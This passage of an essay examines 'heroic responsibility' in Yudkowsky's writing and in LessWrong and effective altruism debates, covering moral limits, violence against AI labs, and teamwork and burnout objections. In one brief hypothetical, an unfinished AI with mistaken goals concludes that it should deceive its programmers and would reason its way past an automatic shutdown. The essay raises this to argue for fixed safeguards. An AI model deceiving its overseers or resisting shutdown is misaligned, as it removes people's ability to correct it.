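Yudkowsky also warns against cynicism in the same chapter. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch a drug that nobody could legally sell across state lines, and he cites them as evidence against blaming a failure of American healthcare that kills babies on parents not caring. People who look for broken institutions will find them everywhere, so they need to check each explanation against what people do.

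### Waiting for permission

Some people see a neglected problem but don't try to solve it because they feel they lack the standing. Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017) is an imaginary conversation about this, set in 2010, when he was starting HPMOR. A character called Pat Modesto is appalled to learn that Yudkowsky gives the story a 10% chance of becoming the most-reviewed Harry Potter fan fiction, on a site with more than 500,000 of them. Pat thinks 0.1% would be generous. Yudkowsky answers no when Pat asks whether he has written any Harry Potter fiction before, has consulted the leading authors or can name a single award in the field.

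When Yudkowsky announces an attempt that exceeds his social standing, Pat wants proof that he already has the standing to make it. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks it happens because most people feel you need a certain status before you may reach for a higher one, so merely trying counts as claiming too much, whatever your chances are.

A second critic, Maude Stevens, feels the same way about AI alignment. She first says that other researchers are already working on it. When that fails, she says that grantmakers must have examined the problem and found it unimportant, and then that they must be wisely waiting for the right moment. If any of these claims were true, an outsider could not have noticed an important problem that the experts had missed. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, asks which grantmaker earns less if alignment turns out to be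 important and neglected. If none does, he thinks the neglect needs no further explanation.

The dialogue is a good description of a real mistake, assuming that someone must be handling a problem because important people exist. But it is weak evidence that people should ignore Pat, because Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the argument and wrote down the 10% figure after the story had succeeded. Someone with a worthless theory of physics could read the dialogue and feel just as encouraged.

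Yudkowsky answers the physics comparison by arguing that a physicist has to find the one true law, whereas many different books could have become the most popular fan fiction. But by that test AI alignment looks more like physics. In the dialogue he calls it a much more constrained problem than writing fiction, with many requirements to satisfy at once and little room for error. The stakes also differ, since a bad fan fiction wastes only its author's spare time.

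When Pat asks whether he would claim that the project is important enough to be worthwhile even with a 0.0001% chance of success, he replies, "I never say that. Ever." He thinks a problem's importance can't make up for having almost no chance of solving it.

### The light bulbs

Yudkowsky's best example of the third step concerns his partner, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a light box hadn't worked, but spending part of the winter in Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that if sunlight worked where a small lamp hadn't, the next thing to try was a lot more light.

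He searched online for anyone who had tested this, found no one, and went ahead anyway. His first bulbs, cheap ones from Hong Kong, were dim and had poor colour, so he bought better ones. He ended up with 65 in the living room and 65 in the bedroom, for about $600.

While waiting for an early batch of bulbs, he commented on a post by Swimmer963, the nurse whose doubts began LessWrong's 2014 debate. He wrote there that he didn't think he would have sent Brienne to Chile or built the lights without "that strange concept of responsibility". He knew of a very wealthy person with the same disorder who had flown south for a few weeks but had never built a stronger lighting system. He supposed that "some part of their brain thought they'd done enough".

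The lights seemed to work. Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer bulbs. Yudkowsky still said he would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

His book inspired a later trial of a similar treatment, and he helped the researchers find funding for it. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients to four weeks of either spending at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home or sitting in front of a standard light box for 30 minutes a day. All 62 patients who started treatment were still available at the end, and both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. This doesn't settle Brienne's case, because the trial's patients responded to light boxes, which had already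 failed for her.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky had picked an example that happened to work. A policy should be judged by how well it performs over many cases when nobody knows the answer beforehand. The objection is fair if the story is used as evidence that amateurs outperform doctors. But the third step needs only the weaker claim that people often give up while cheap and fairly safe options remain. Spending $600 on bulbs would have been a reasonable experiment even if it had failed.

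A less flattering story in *Living in an Inadequate World* may support the step better. A dermatologist once gave Yudkowsky a steroid cream for dandruff. It didn't work, but because he had seen a doctor, he concluded that little more could be done. Eight years later he read that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand and mostly got rid of the dandruff. A reader pointed out that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if the treatment doesn't work. Yudkowsky never mentions going back, so he may have needed only to tell the dermatologist that the cream had failed, rather than to outsmart the medical system.

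Both stories are about problems that one person could solve at home. Yudkowsky could buy every bulb himself and needed only Brienne's agreement. His own theory predicts that larger problems will be different. He writes that grossly inadequate systems tend to be "unfixable by individual non-billionaires", because several things are broken at once and everyone inside is already competing hard for money and prestige. The incentives that leave a problem for an outsider to find can also stop the outsider from solving it. This is the weakest point in the case for applying heroic responsibility to civilisation-scale risks, because the second step is meant to support the fifth but also gives a reason to doubt that the effort will succeed.

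### The harm of doing nothing

The 2025 speaker made the fullest case for the fourth step. The speaker accepted that extreme poverty and child deaths had fallen enormously over the past few centuries, but didn't expect the future to go well by default. People kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year, the speaker said, and work on making AI safe was not keeping pace with work on making it more capable. The speaker added that if AI makes most people's labour less valuable, powerful people will lose one of their main reasons for sharing wealth and power.

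The speaker blamed all these problems on apathy among people who could easily afford to help. Effective altruists tend to take a person's generosity as fixed and ask how to spend it best. They encourage people to give away 10% of their income, and rarely ask what would make someone want to give 90%. The speaker also thought effective altruists worried too much about mistakes in execution and too little about missed opportunities, and wanted them to feel more heroic responsibility. The speaker set limits on this, including non-violence and hard constraints on what people may do for a good cause.

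A critic replied in the comments that heroic responsibility seemed to have a bad track record, even leaving aside FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse had badly damaged the movement. The critic said, for example, that people leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything. The speaker had never heard of anyone doing that, and argued that far more harm comes from people who take too little responsibility, such as billionaires who could do much more about poverty or AI risk. This harm is harder to see because these are "mostly failures of omission".

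The speaker thought the dispute depended on how well things will go by default and how easy it is to do good compared with causing harm. The speaker was pessimistic about the first and fairly optimistic about the second, as long as people stick to things that common sense calls good. Fraud and violence used to carry out a clever plan usually turn out to be as bad as they look.

The critic then agreed that the world would be better if more people thought like effective altruists, and said the warning was only for effective altruists. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about what to tell a small group of people who already take these problems seriously. The speaker doubted that most of the group put much weight on impact when choosing jobs or making donations.

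The speaker is probably right that omission does more total harm than heroic responsibility. But nearly everyone does nothing about most grave problems, so this would be true even if heroic responsibility usually went wrong for those who tried it. Somebody deciding whether to adopt it needs to know what happens when one more person does, which the totals don't show.

### AI risk as the test case

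Yudkowsky's career is the clearest example of someone following the five steps. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. *Hero Licensing* describes a field in 2010 where only his group and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could reasonably claim to be working on the problem. Researchers would happily discuss self-improving AI over coffee, but these conversations didn't change what they worked on.

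Yudkowsky attributed the silence to incentives rather than a lack of useful work to do, and tried to build an organisation with different ones. Individual donors funded MIRI, so its staff could spend years on a risky problem without having to publish constantly. In return, they gave up competing with academics for space in the best journals. When Yudkowsky explained this to people in Europe who worked on existential risk, he found that they heard it as a claim that MIRI was better than academia.

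A 2025 estimate put about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, such as policy, up from the same analyst's figures of 300 and 100 for 2022. The field was still tiny compared with the rest of AI, where by one estimate 300 to 1,000 people worked for every one on safety.

About 1,100 people now work on AI safety, so the first step is no longer true as I stated it. A more accurate version is that many people have part of the problem as their job, but nobody's job is to make sure that the whole turns out well. Someone who tests AI models for deception and reports the results is in the same position as the lift engineer. A newcomer in 2010 could contribute by working on almost anything, but one today first has to find out what others are doing.

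However much credit Yudkowsky deserves for the field's growth, he hasn't succeeded by his own standard, because he set out to get the problem solved and it isn't solved.

### From "nobody is doing this" to "I must"

Even if the first four steps are true, they don't show that any particular person has to act. "Nobody is doing this" may just mean that I haven't looked hard enough. After Yudkowsky had put up the first hundred or so light bulbs, he spent $6 on a used academic book to check whether anyone had already run the experiment. There may also be a good reason why nobody is doing it, or I may not be able to help.

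Even if I rule all of this out, I still know only that somebody should act. If 50 people read the five steps and the problem needs two people, the argument doesn't establish which two should act. To decide, they would have to compare their skills, their savings and what else they could be doing, none of which is covered in the five steps.

The usual reply, as with Wei Dai's puzzle, is that people choose the burden. In his comment about the lights, Yudkowsky said that "you can't make a heroic effort to save everyone", and quoted HPMOR's Dumbledore, who tells Harry that a chessboard has only one king. On this reading, the fifth step is an invitation. Someone needs to take responsibility for the problem, and a person who cares about it and is well placed to help has good reason to volunteer.

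I think this version of the argument works, but it is weaker than Harry's. If people are free to decline the burden, the fourth step gives no grounds for blaming them when they do, though they may still have ordinary moral duties to help. The step only explains why problems like this depend on volunteers.

### Why anyone would volunteer

The speaker's answer to that question drew on *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book profiling extreme do-gooders. MacFarquhar writes that the difference between do-gooders and everyone else is that "for do-gooders, it is always wartime". She observes that war expands people's sense of duty. They start to treat strangers on their own side as family, and sacrifices that would look fanatical in peacetime become normal. Some people hate this and long for ordinary life, while others remember it as the time when they felt most alive.

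The comparison explains why heroic responsibility attracts people as well as burdening them. It gives them an urgent purpose and makes smaller worries seem unimportant. The speaker reported much more joy and meaning since deciding to live this way. But after first discovering effective altruism, the speaker had sometimes felt so guilty about the lives that more thought and work might have saved that they compared themselves to a serial killer. The second half of the talk was about replacing guilt with generosity and gratitude, largely through meditation. One reader who had meditated for years said it hadn't transformed them, and suspected that heroic responsibility depends more on genes or early childhood than on anything a talk can teach.

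MacFarquhar's comparison is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a chosen burden. She writes that do-gooders consider themselves "conscripted by duty", and conscripts don't choose to serve. People can volunteer and then feel bound, as many soldiers have, but a soldier in a war is surrounded by others who expect the same sacrifices. Someone who takes on AI risk while their friends carry on as normal has much less support. MacFarquhar thinks people behave differently in wartime partly because expectations change. The speaker hoped student organisers could change expectations in peacetime by running groups where serious moral effort was normal and enjoyable.

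## The view that it must stay within moral limits

In war, soldiers are allowed to deceive and kill for their side, and a person who feels that it is always wartime could decide that they may do the same. Many defenders of heroic responsibility reject that reasoning. They hold that a person is responsible for the outcome and must also keep to moral constraints while pursuing it.

Suppose the board and the regulator have both ignored the lift engineer. She could forge a test report in which the brake fails in mild weather, or secretly damage a lift to force the company to recall the model. On the bounded view, she may do neither. But her responsibility doesn't end there, so she has to keep looking for an honest method, such as repeating the cold-weather test in front of a journalist.

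Yudkowsky argued for limits of this kind in October 2008, the same month as his essays on trying and on doing the impossible.

### Why a sincere reason can be weak evidence

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) starts from a pattern in which revolutionaries believe they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and then power corrupts them too. He suggests an evolutionary explanation. Some of our ancestors sincerely believed they should take over for the good of the tribe, then used their position to benefit themselves, and so left more descendants. Those descendants inherited both the sincere belief and the self-serving behaviour.

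He calls a brain like this "corrupted hardware". A person has no other brain to check it with, so when seizing power seems righteous, its righteousness feels like a fact about the situation. That feeling is weak evidence, because people would have it whether or not they were right.

His remedy is a rule that names the suspect behaviour and forbids it outright, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He considered a rule against seizing power when it only *seems* to benefit the tribe, but anyone about to seize power would answer that in their case it really does.

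This is a consequentialist argument for rules that look anti-consequentialist. Yudkowsky supports a strict rule against murder because he thinks human beings who allow themselves exceptions get terrible results, not because he thinks murder is wrong regardless of its results. Creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm they did by benefiting themselves, would need the opposite rule. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

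Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which a train will kill five people unless you push one innocent person in front of it. Yudkowsky offers the reply that a human being can never be as certain of the facts as the story requires, but he admits that this seems to him like a dodge. He points out that people do face such choices, and that every legal system accepts jailing some number of innocent people in order to jail the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down.

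Yudkowsky would let a well-designed AI push the person. He thought the tendency to be corrupted by power was a specific product of human evolution and would not appear in software by accident. An early commenter objected that corrupted humans would write the software. The objection matters because Yudkowsky hoped at the time to build such an AI, and deciding to build one is a human decision about an enormous amount of power.

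### The arithmetic of an exception

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people each feel sure that breaking a moral constraint would do great good, and one of them is right. Breaking it gains 10 when the person is right and loses 1 when they are wrong, so the average result is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89.

The one person who is right would do better to act, but feels the same as the other 99. In *Ethical Injunctions*, published six days after the first essay, Yudkowsky compares the situation to a lottery: "fair lottery tickets can win, but you can't justifiably buy them". Robbing a bank for the greater good might occasionally be right, but nobody can know that their own case is one of the exceptions.

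The average becomes positive once the gain exceeds 99. This is awkward for anyone working on a civilisation-scale risk, who may believe that billions of lives are at stake. A large enough gain would justify acting on a conviction that is almost always wrong. Defenders of the rule can reply that the other numbers will change as the gain grows.

| Case | Chance of being right | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Average result |
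|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | −0.89 |
| Only the gain grows | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 | +9.01 |
| The loss grows too | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | −89 |
| The conviction is less reliable | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | −0.90 |

The loss is likely to grow because someone with enough power to rescue the world usually has enough to wreck it. The conviction may become less reliable because the same biased brain estimates the gain, and someone who wants permission can get it by imagining higher stakes.

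Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for caution is that some kinds of action are "black-swan bets", which often turn out fine but occasionally go badly wrong for reasons the person never considered. In the second row of the table, a 1-in-100 chance of an unforeseen loss of 2,000 would lower the average outcome by 20, from +9.01 to −10.99. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor.

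A clever person could include all these corrections in the calculation and still get a positive answer. Yudkowsky expected this, and replied that the person making the corrections is the same one who made the original mistake. He imagines an unfinished AI whose programmers have made an error in its goals, and which concludes that it should deceive them. The programmers would want it to shut down automatically at that point. If it first recalculated whether shutting down was wise, it would rely on its faulty goals and decide to carry on. For the same reason, he says, people should not wait for a moment of temptation to decide whether they are wiser than their ethics.

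He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted looser rules. Some had urged him to lie about advanced AI to win more support, but none of them mentioned that he would have to protect the lie from every truth that might expose it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that following the rule will sometimes mean letting a disaster happen. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme. A watchman caught them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo and let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and 18 people died. Yudkowsky "can't say a word against it", though he adds that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. He ends the essay unsure whether he can endorse any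 rule that holds in every possible situation, so he defends this one only as a very strong presumption.

The argument's main weakness is its lack of data. Yudkowsky refers to "historical statistics" on where this kind of reasoning leads but gives none, although the answer depends heavily on them. If such convictions were right one time in three, the original example would come out at +2.67.

### A defence in 2025 and a proposed patch

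In 2025 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that heroic responsibility, or something like it, was contributing to the race between AI companies. The idea also seemed to justify OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in fighting the board that had tried to fire him. One commenter replied that anyone who used the idea this way had misunderstood it. On this reading, heroic responsibility obliges a person to win "without stepping outside the bounds of deontology" and without motivated reasoning (arguing towards the conclusion one already wants).

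The commenter's best evidence came from Yudkowsky's later fiction, which includes a man whose "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure". When this character considers a drastic act, he doesn't count his own desperation or sacrifice as reasons to expect success. This is useful advice, because an act can feel effective just because it requires a great sacrifice.

A line the commenter quoted from HPMOR helps the defence less. It describes the headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, as someone who in the last resort does what is right whatever he must sacrifice, "even if it meant breaking your bounds". Making a sacrifice yourself is very different from imposing one on others, but the defence depends on people keeping their bounds.

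Another commenter proposed an extra rule against actions that look very harmful overall from the perspective of some notable group, and thought it could deal with most of the danger. The rule is partly a guard against the unilateralist's curse, in which an act becomes too likely because any one of several people can do it alone. It makes would-be heroes consider other people's judgements, so a company building superhuman AI would have to take account of the people who expect the AI to kill them. But the hero still decides which groups are notable. Applied strictly, the rule would also have let slaveholders veto abolition. The commenter conceded that it might be too subtle in practice.

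Dai replied that the patch was untried, seemed quite risky and might not work. Societies already limit the damage that biased or destructive people can do, through boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers. Dai thought heroic responsibility undermines these protections, because it implies that a person should ignore a board or a judge when necessary to get the job done. People who accept this also lose the moral standing to criticise others for doing the same. Dai considered it irresponsible to spread the idea until there was reason to think the patch was an improvement.

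The proposer doubted that the existing protections made much difference in the case of AI. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the patch would do any better.

### School rules and moral constraints

The view that heroic responsibility has moral limits also has to be reconciled with the speech on LessWrong's reference page, where Harry says that following the school rules is no excuse and demands "whatever it takes".

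School rules differ from moral constraints, though. A headmaster can change a curfew, which helps the school run smoothly, but he can't waive the constraint against maiming people, which protects the potential victims. If Hermione breaks curfew to rescue Hannah, she wrongs nobody. Maiming the bullies might also protect the girls permanently, but nothing in the scene suggests that Harry is recommending it.

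Harry's speech doesn't rule out the bounded version of heroic responsibility. Someone can agree with him that following the rules doesn't finish Hermione's job, and still use moral rules to decide what not to do. But "whatever it takes" then has to mean "whatever permissible thing it takes", and this brings back one excuse. If maiming the bullies really were the only way to stop them, Hermione would have to say that she failed because she refused to do it. Harry's attack on Batman's code shows that he would not accept this, so the bounded version is a correction to his speech rather than an interpretation of it.

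The distinction also doesn't settle Dai's examples. A board's decision resembles a school rule because an institution made it and can reverse it, but it may also protect people from a leader who has gone wrong. An executive who sees it as only a school rule can override it and sincerely believe they have kept every moral constraint. Anyone about to dismiss a rule as red tape needs to ask first whom it protects, and should be most careful when it protects other people from them.

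### Harry's vow

Near the end of the novel, the dark wizard Voldemort has reason to fear a prophecy about Harry destroying the world. He forces Harry to take an Unbreakable Vow, a magical promise that he is physically unable to break, against risking that outcome. The Vow resembles a moral constraint in that it only forbids actions and, as Harry points out, doesn't oblige him to take any. It also forbids him from making certain dangerous decisions without consulting Hermione.

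By *Chapter 119* of HPMOR, Harry has defeated Voldemort and holds the Philosopher's Stone, which can restore one person to full health every 234 seconds. He plans a hospital that will save every dying witch and wizard. Next he wants to end the secrecy around magic and offer healing to the six billion people without magic. When he tries to announce this, the Vow keeps his lips from moving. He then realises that one of those six billion people would sooner or later use magic to create antimatter, a plague or something worse. He would like to rationalise the danger away, but the Vow prevents that too.

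Harry's motives are good, and his plan follows from feeling responsible for everyone who is dying. In the last chapter he concludes that without the Vow he would have looked for some clever way around the problem, refused to wait a few more years and ended the world. The Vow could stop him only because he already knew about the danger on some level. It kept him from talking himself out of what he knew, the failure Yudkowsky had warned about in 2008.

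The chapter's second safeguard works over thousands of years. Harry inherits a stone rod from Merlin that gives access to dangerous magical secrets. Merlin also restricted how the most dangerous knowledge could spread, and the rod's holders can't override this restriction even if they seem sane, have taken an Unbreakable Vow and honestly believe that the world will otherwise end. Harry at first thinks Merlin was an idiot. Merlin allowed no exceptions because he expected the rod to pass one day to someone whose flaws were too subtle to detect, so a single loophole would eventually lead to disaster.

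These scenes fit Yudkowsky's distrust of an unrestrained Harry, but they are weaker evidence that Harry comes to accept moral constraints in general. The Vow doesn't stop him from killing Voldemort's followers to save himself and others. In the conversation where it prevents him from announcing his plan, he says he will close the wizards' prison whatever their parliament says, and that the school will secede from Britain if the parliament interferes with the Stone. The plan he couldn't announce included refusing healing to people who opposed him.

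Nobody outside the novel can take an Unbreakable Vow. A private promise depends on the same person who will later want an exception, so the closest real equivalents are checks that other people control, such as courts and boards. This supports Dai's side of the argument more than Harry's.

### Law and violence in the campaign against AI

Yudkowsky's public demands have been for laws, even though he believes that superhuman AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. A simple count of the lives at stake would seem to justify almost any act that prevented it. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that every leading AI lab should be shut down and that all should be "treated the same way by the law".

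He explained his position on violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He accepts that the treaty would depend on force. If a country built an unmonitored datacentre and diplomacy failed, he would want the treaty's members to destroy it with conventional weapons.

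Yudkowsky distinguishes state force from private violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the state won't shoot them for tax evasion, but nobody can learn the rules of every angry stranger. He wants Altman to face the same laws as everyone else and to fear no other violence, "nor fire in the night". A treaty also fits his older argument about corrupted hardware, since it would require many governments to agree, not just one person's conviction.

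His main argument against private violence is that it wouldn't work. If one chief executive disappeared, the company would appoint another, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because the rest of the field would reach the same outcome slightly later. He compares a desperate activist to the parent of a child with cancer, who can't cure the child by killing puppies, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. He also wrote that the attack had hurt the cause and that the movement's leaders were begging people not to be violent. A commenter had heard that at least two activist groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had already rejected the attacker's open interest in violence.

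Yudkowsky chose this argument because he thought some people won't listen to an appeal to morals but anyone can see the point of not doing something useless. But it invites debate about whether violence works, and commenters soon started one. One offered the American revolutionaries as a counterexample, along with former members of the Weathermen, a militant American group, who now hold university posts. Another answered that the members' good jobs don't show that the group achieved its aims. A third, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. A fourth objected to equating lawful force with the state, since states can be capricious and Parliament had fought Charles I in the name of law.

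The most useful criticism came from a commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky but thought the comparison with puppies would never persuade the attacker. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman is helping to drive AI development, so the attacker may have thought that removing him would slow it down.

A person who reasons like this has calculated that the benefits outweigh the harms. If someone says the calculation is wrong, the person can change a number and try again. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is a better safeguard than correcting the calculation, because it implies that they should distrust any calculation that favours setting fire to a house, even if they can't find a mistake in it.

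A commenter in the 2025 debate had worried about the same kind of person. The commenter wrote that many people seem to hear "work hard" as "do some crazy violent action", perhaps because organising violence was once a good way to rise in a tribe. The commenter wanted to reach people who would respond by learning how things work and testing solutions, without also reaching those who would hurt anyone who disagreed, but didn't know how.

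## The objection that it damages teams and wears people out

Nearly everyone who adopts heroic responsibility will have colleagues, so its effect on teams matters even if few of them ever consider violence. In 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who posts on LessWrong as Swimmer963, considered what the idea would do to a workplace like hers. She predicted that if average people in average conditions took it up as a virtue, they would all get in one another's way and 99% of them would quit within a year.

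### A hospital where nobody sees the whole case

Her post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on his time as a hospital intern. An intern sees an odd test result and describes it to a specialist, who knows nothing else about the patient. The specialist recommends a technetium scan but doesn't know how to perform one. A nurse takes the patient to the scanner without knowing why, and the technician produces a number. The specialist uses the number to make a diagnosis, a second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and another nurse gives it. The patient gets better, though nobody involved understood the whole case.

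Now suppose everyone in the chain felt responsible for the patient's recovery and refused to use their role as an excuse. The pharmacist would want to review the scan, and the technician would want to question the specialist. Some of these checks would catch mistakes. But they would all take time from other patients, and the pharmacist knows less about scans than the people she would be checking.

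One of Dixon-Luinenburg's own cases shows how hard it is to judge a colleague's decision. Her patient weighed 600 pounds and was in heart failure, with fluid backing up into his lungs. Higher doses of the drugs that remove fluid could have destroyed his kidneys. Normally the staff would have put him on a ventilator around the third day, but at his weight that would have meant about six months in hospital. When a commenter asked whether she had been too timid about her own treatment plan, she answered that she and the doctor hadn't disagreed much and that he had a good reason to wait. A bolder nurse who considered only the patient's trouble breathing might have mistaken the delay for neglect.

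She decided not to tell the other nurses on her unit about heroic responsibility. They were competent and cared about their work, and she expected they would either think she had a low opinion of them or accept the idea and burn out. By then it had become part of her values, and she thought she would probably leave nursing because of it. It bothered her to hold a belief she thought would harm her colleagues.

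One commenter thought she had misjudged the nurses. The commenter argued that everyone has worked under an ineffective boss, and that nurses already help each other and their patients in ways their job descriptions don't require, so they would probably agree that following the rules isn't enough. That seems right about Harry's line on rules, but nurses are less likely to welcome "it's always your fault" at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

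### Who answers for a mistake

Another commenter argued that a hospital needs clear rules about who is responsible for what, even though the rules sometimes lead to bad results. If anyone can reopen any decision, the staff will spend their time arguing. The hospital also can't hold anyone to account. If everybody is responsible for everything and Alice makes a mistake, the hospital can't blame her without also blaming Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin for failing to stop her.

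This is a problem for Harry's fault analysis too. If an investigation blames all five people equally, the hospital doesn't learn whose training to improve. But the objection applies mainly to an institution that makes heroic responsibility its policy. A nurse can privately treat a patient's recovery as her own problem while the hospital still records that Alice gave the wrong dose.

A third commenter preferred *subsidiarity*, an idea they knew from the blogger Fred Clark. On this view, everyone is responsible, but in different ways depending on their training, position and closeness to the problem. The people best placed to deal with it should act first, and others should support them, taking over only if the first group can't do the job. A nurse watches a patient's symptoms all day while the doctor reads a chart, so she should be able to start a review when the symptoms don't fit the diagnosis.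 She could ask the doctor what she should expect to see if the diagnosis is right, which tests it without starting a fight.

The same commenter wanted better systems rather than more determined staff. In 2014 a Dallas hospital sent home Thomas Eric Duncan, a man with Ebola who had recently arrived from Liberia. The commenter thought that an automatic alert linking his travel to his high fever, which would work even when staff were exhausted, might have saved his life and protected the people he later infected.

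This commenter believed that people rarely fail to act because they don't feel responsible. More often, they don't know that the system is about to fail, or what to do when it does. That may describe Duncan's case, but the lift engineer knows about the brake and whom to ring, and lacks only a reason to ring again after sending the report.

### The reply that the system is part of the job

Defenders answered that anyone responsible for patients must also be responsible for the hospital that treats them. One wrote that if interrupting the process would do more harm than good, heroic responsibility means you must "shut up and watch others make horrible mistakes". If patients are safer when the hospital holds particular people to account, everyone has a responsibility to protect that rule. Another defender pointed out that a nurse doesn't farm her own wheat in case the baker lets her down, because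 her patients need the time.

This reply succeeds as a defence of the concept. Heroic responsibility doesn't require a person to meddle, and a nurse who wrecks her ward's routine has failed by its standard. But Dixon-Luinenburg was predicting what average people would do with the idea. To apply it as the reply suggests, they would have to foresee how an interruption will affect the whole hospital, which nobody in Alexander's chain can see.

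A commenter who worked in software wrote that, in their experience, the "heroically responsible" developer is the newcomer who wants to move the project to another programming language without knowing how much existing code the team would have to adapt, or who demands tests that already exist. The newcomer would sincerely claim to be protecting the project.

Heroics can also keep a bad system running. One commenter noted that managers call this "firefighting mode". Suppose a ward is always short of nurses, and the nurses it has skip breaks and take extra shifts to cover. The patients get care, so the managers have little reason to hire anyone, and the nurses eventually leave. By the standard of heroic responsibility, the nurses are solving the wrong problem. They want a ward that works, and they might get one sooner by refusing the extra shifts and telling the managers why.

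### A hundred people and one problem

The critic who replied to the 2025 talk to student organisers used numbers to make the team objection. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they finish it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The critic expected that many in the second group would also make things worse. People in this frame of mind cut corners because everything feels urgent, and they undervalue management and maintenance because it is hard to explain how those jobs will save the world. The critic admitted to often thinking this way too.

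The figures are invented, and the result depends on three assumptions. One is that people become 100 times less productive when they aim at the whole problem. Duplicated effort alone wouldn't reduce output that much. Suppose the problem has 100 equal parts, and each of 100 people picks one at random and completes it without consulting the others. The chance that nobody picks a given part is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so on average the group finishes about 63 parts. That wastes a lot of work, but it is far better than 1%. To do as badly as the critic's group, people would also have to take on work they are bad at, or start everything and finish nothing. This does happen. A LessWrong commenter said that most open-source projects die because everyone wants to lead their own version and nobody wants to help with someone else's.

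The critic also assumes that each finished part is useful by itself. Suppose 100 specialists each deliver their own part 99% of the time. If the assumption holds, they will solve 99% of the problem on average. But if the solution works only when all 100 parts are in place, as with a lift, their chance of success is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one more person takes responsibility for the whole and recovers half of the missing parts, each part arrives 99.5% of the time and the chance of success rises to about 61%. The team badly needs someone in this role, but the specialists don't all have to take it on.

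Contrary to the objection's last assumption, a person can be responsible for a whole problem without trying to do all of the work. Wentworth's car dealer is responsible for his advertising but pays somebody else to do it. A person who cares only about the result and can see 99 others at work should look for the part that nobody has taken.

*Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) argues that effective altruists as a group can aim to be "the adults in the room" without every one of them having to feel responsible for the world. The example of the specialists supports this, since the group did much better once a single member watched the whole. But someone deciding whether to be that member usually can't tell how many others have decided to take on that role.

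### The people who would rather help

Dixon-Luinenburg's 2015 post "The Importance of Sidekicks" was for people who don't want to be the hero. She compared herself to Samwise Gamgee, who accompanies the hero Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*. She had never been ambitious and struggled to want to be anything but a nurse. People in the rationalist community kept trying to change this, and she had thought about leaving because of it. She had come to see her lack of ambition as a difference in what drives people, not a failure of rationality. She told readers who felt the same that they mattered, and that the world had an even greater shortage of good sidekicks than of heroes.

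She didn't mean obedience. Her friend Sarah Constantin pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is ruining it. Brienne, whose winter depression had led Yudkowsky to the light bulbs, said that becoming the hero herself would be a personal tragedy, even if it were a triumph for the world.

Yudkowsky endorsed the post and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. "You need a lot of nonheroes per hero," he wrote, though he wasn't sure it was his place to reassure people who had made sacrifices he hadn't. A commenter remembered that Yudkowsky had once advised anyone who knew themselves to be an "NPC", a background character in a game, to give money to other people's projects. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that Yudkowsky no longer felt that way.

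The most serious criticism was that people who call themselves sidekicks make it easy for self-described heroes to exploit them. The critic thought a healthy community would discourage these labels, and that someone who goes looking for a Frodo will find an admirable ordinary person at best, and otherwise a fool or a charlatan. Another commenter distinguished working as an assistant, which stops at six o'clock, from being somebody's assistant day and night. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that, in her limited experience, leaders worry about pushing their helpers too hard, but she accepted that the day-and-night arrangement probably does more damage when it fails.

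The critic has the stronger argument. The danger comes from inconsiderate leaders, and a helper who has built their identity around one person will find it hard to notice that they chose the wrong person. Constantin's version of Sam offers some protection, because he is loyal to the mission.

That version also suggests that a good supporter needs some heroic responsibility. In 2025 a commenter on the dealership explainer wrote that the most valuable employees get a task done, whatever it takes, without needing more of the owner's attention. Wentworth agreed, and had been thinking about a post on why "Hufflepuffs", by which he meant people who like having a role in a team, need the attitude. Hufflepuff is the Hogwarts House known for loyalty and hard work.

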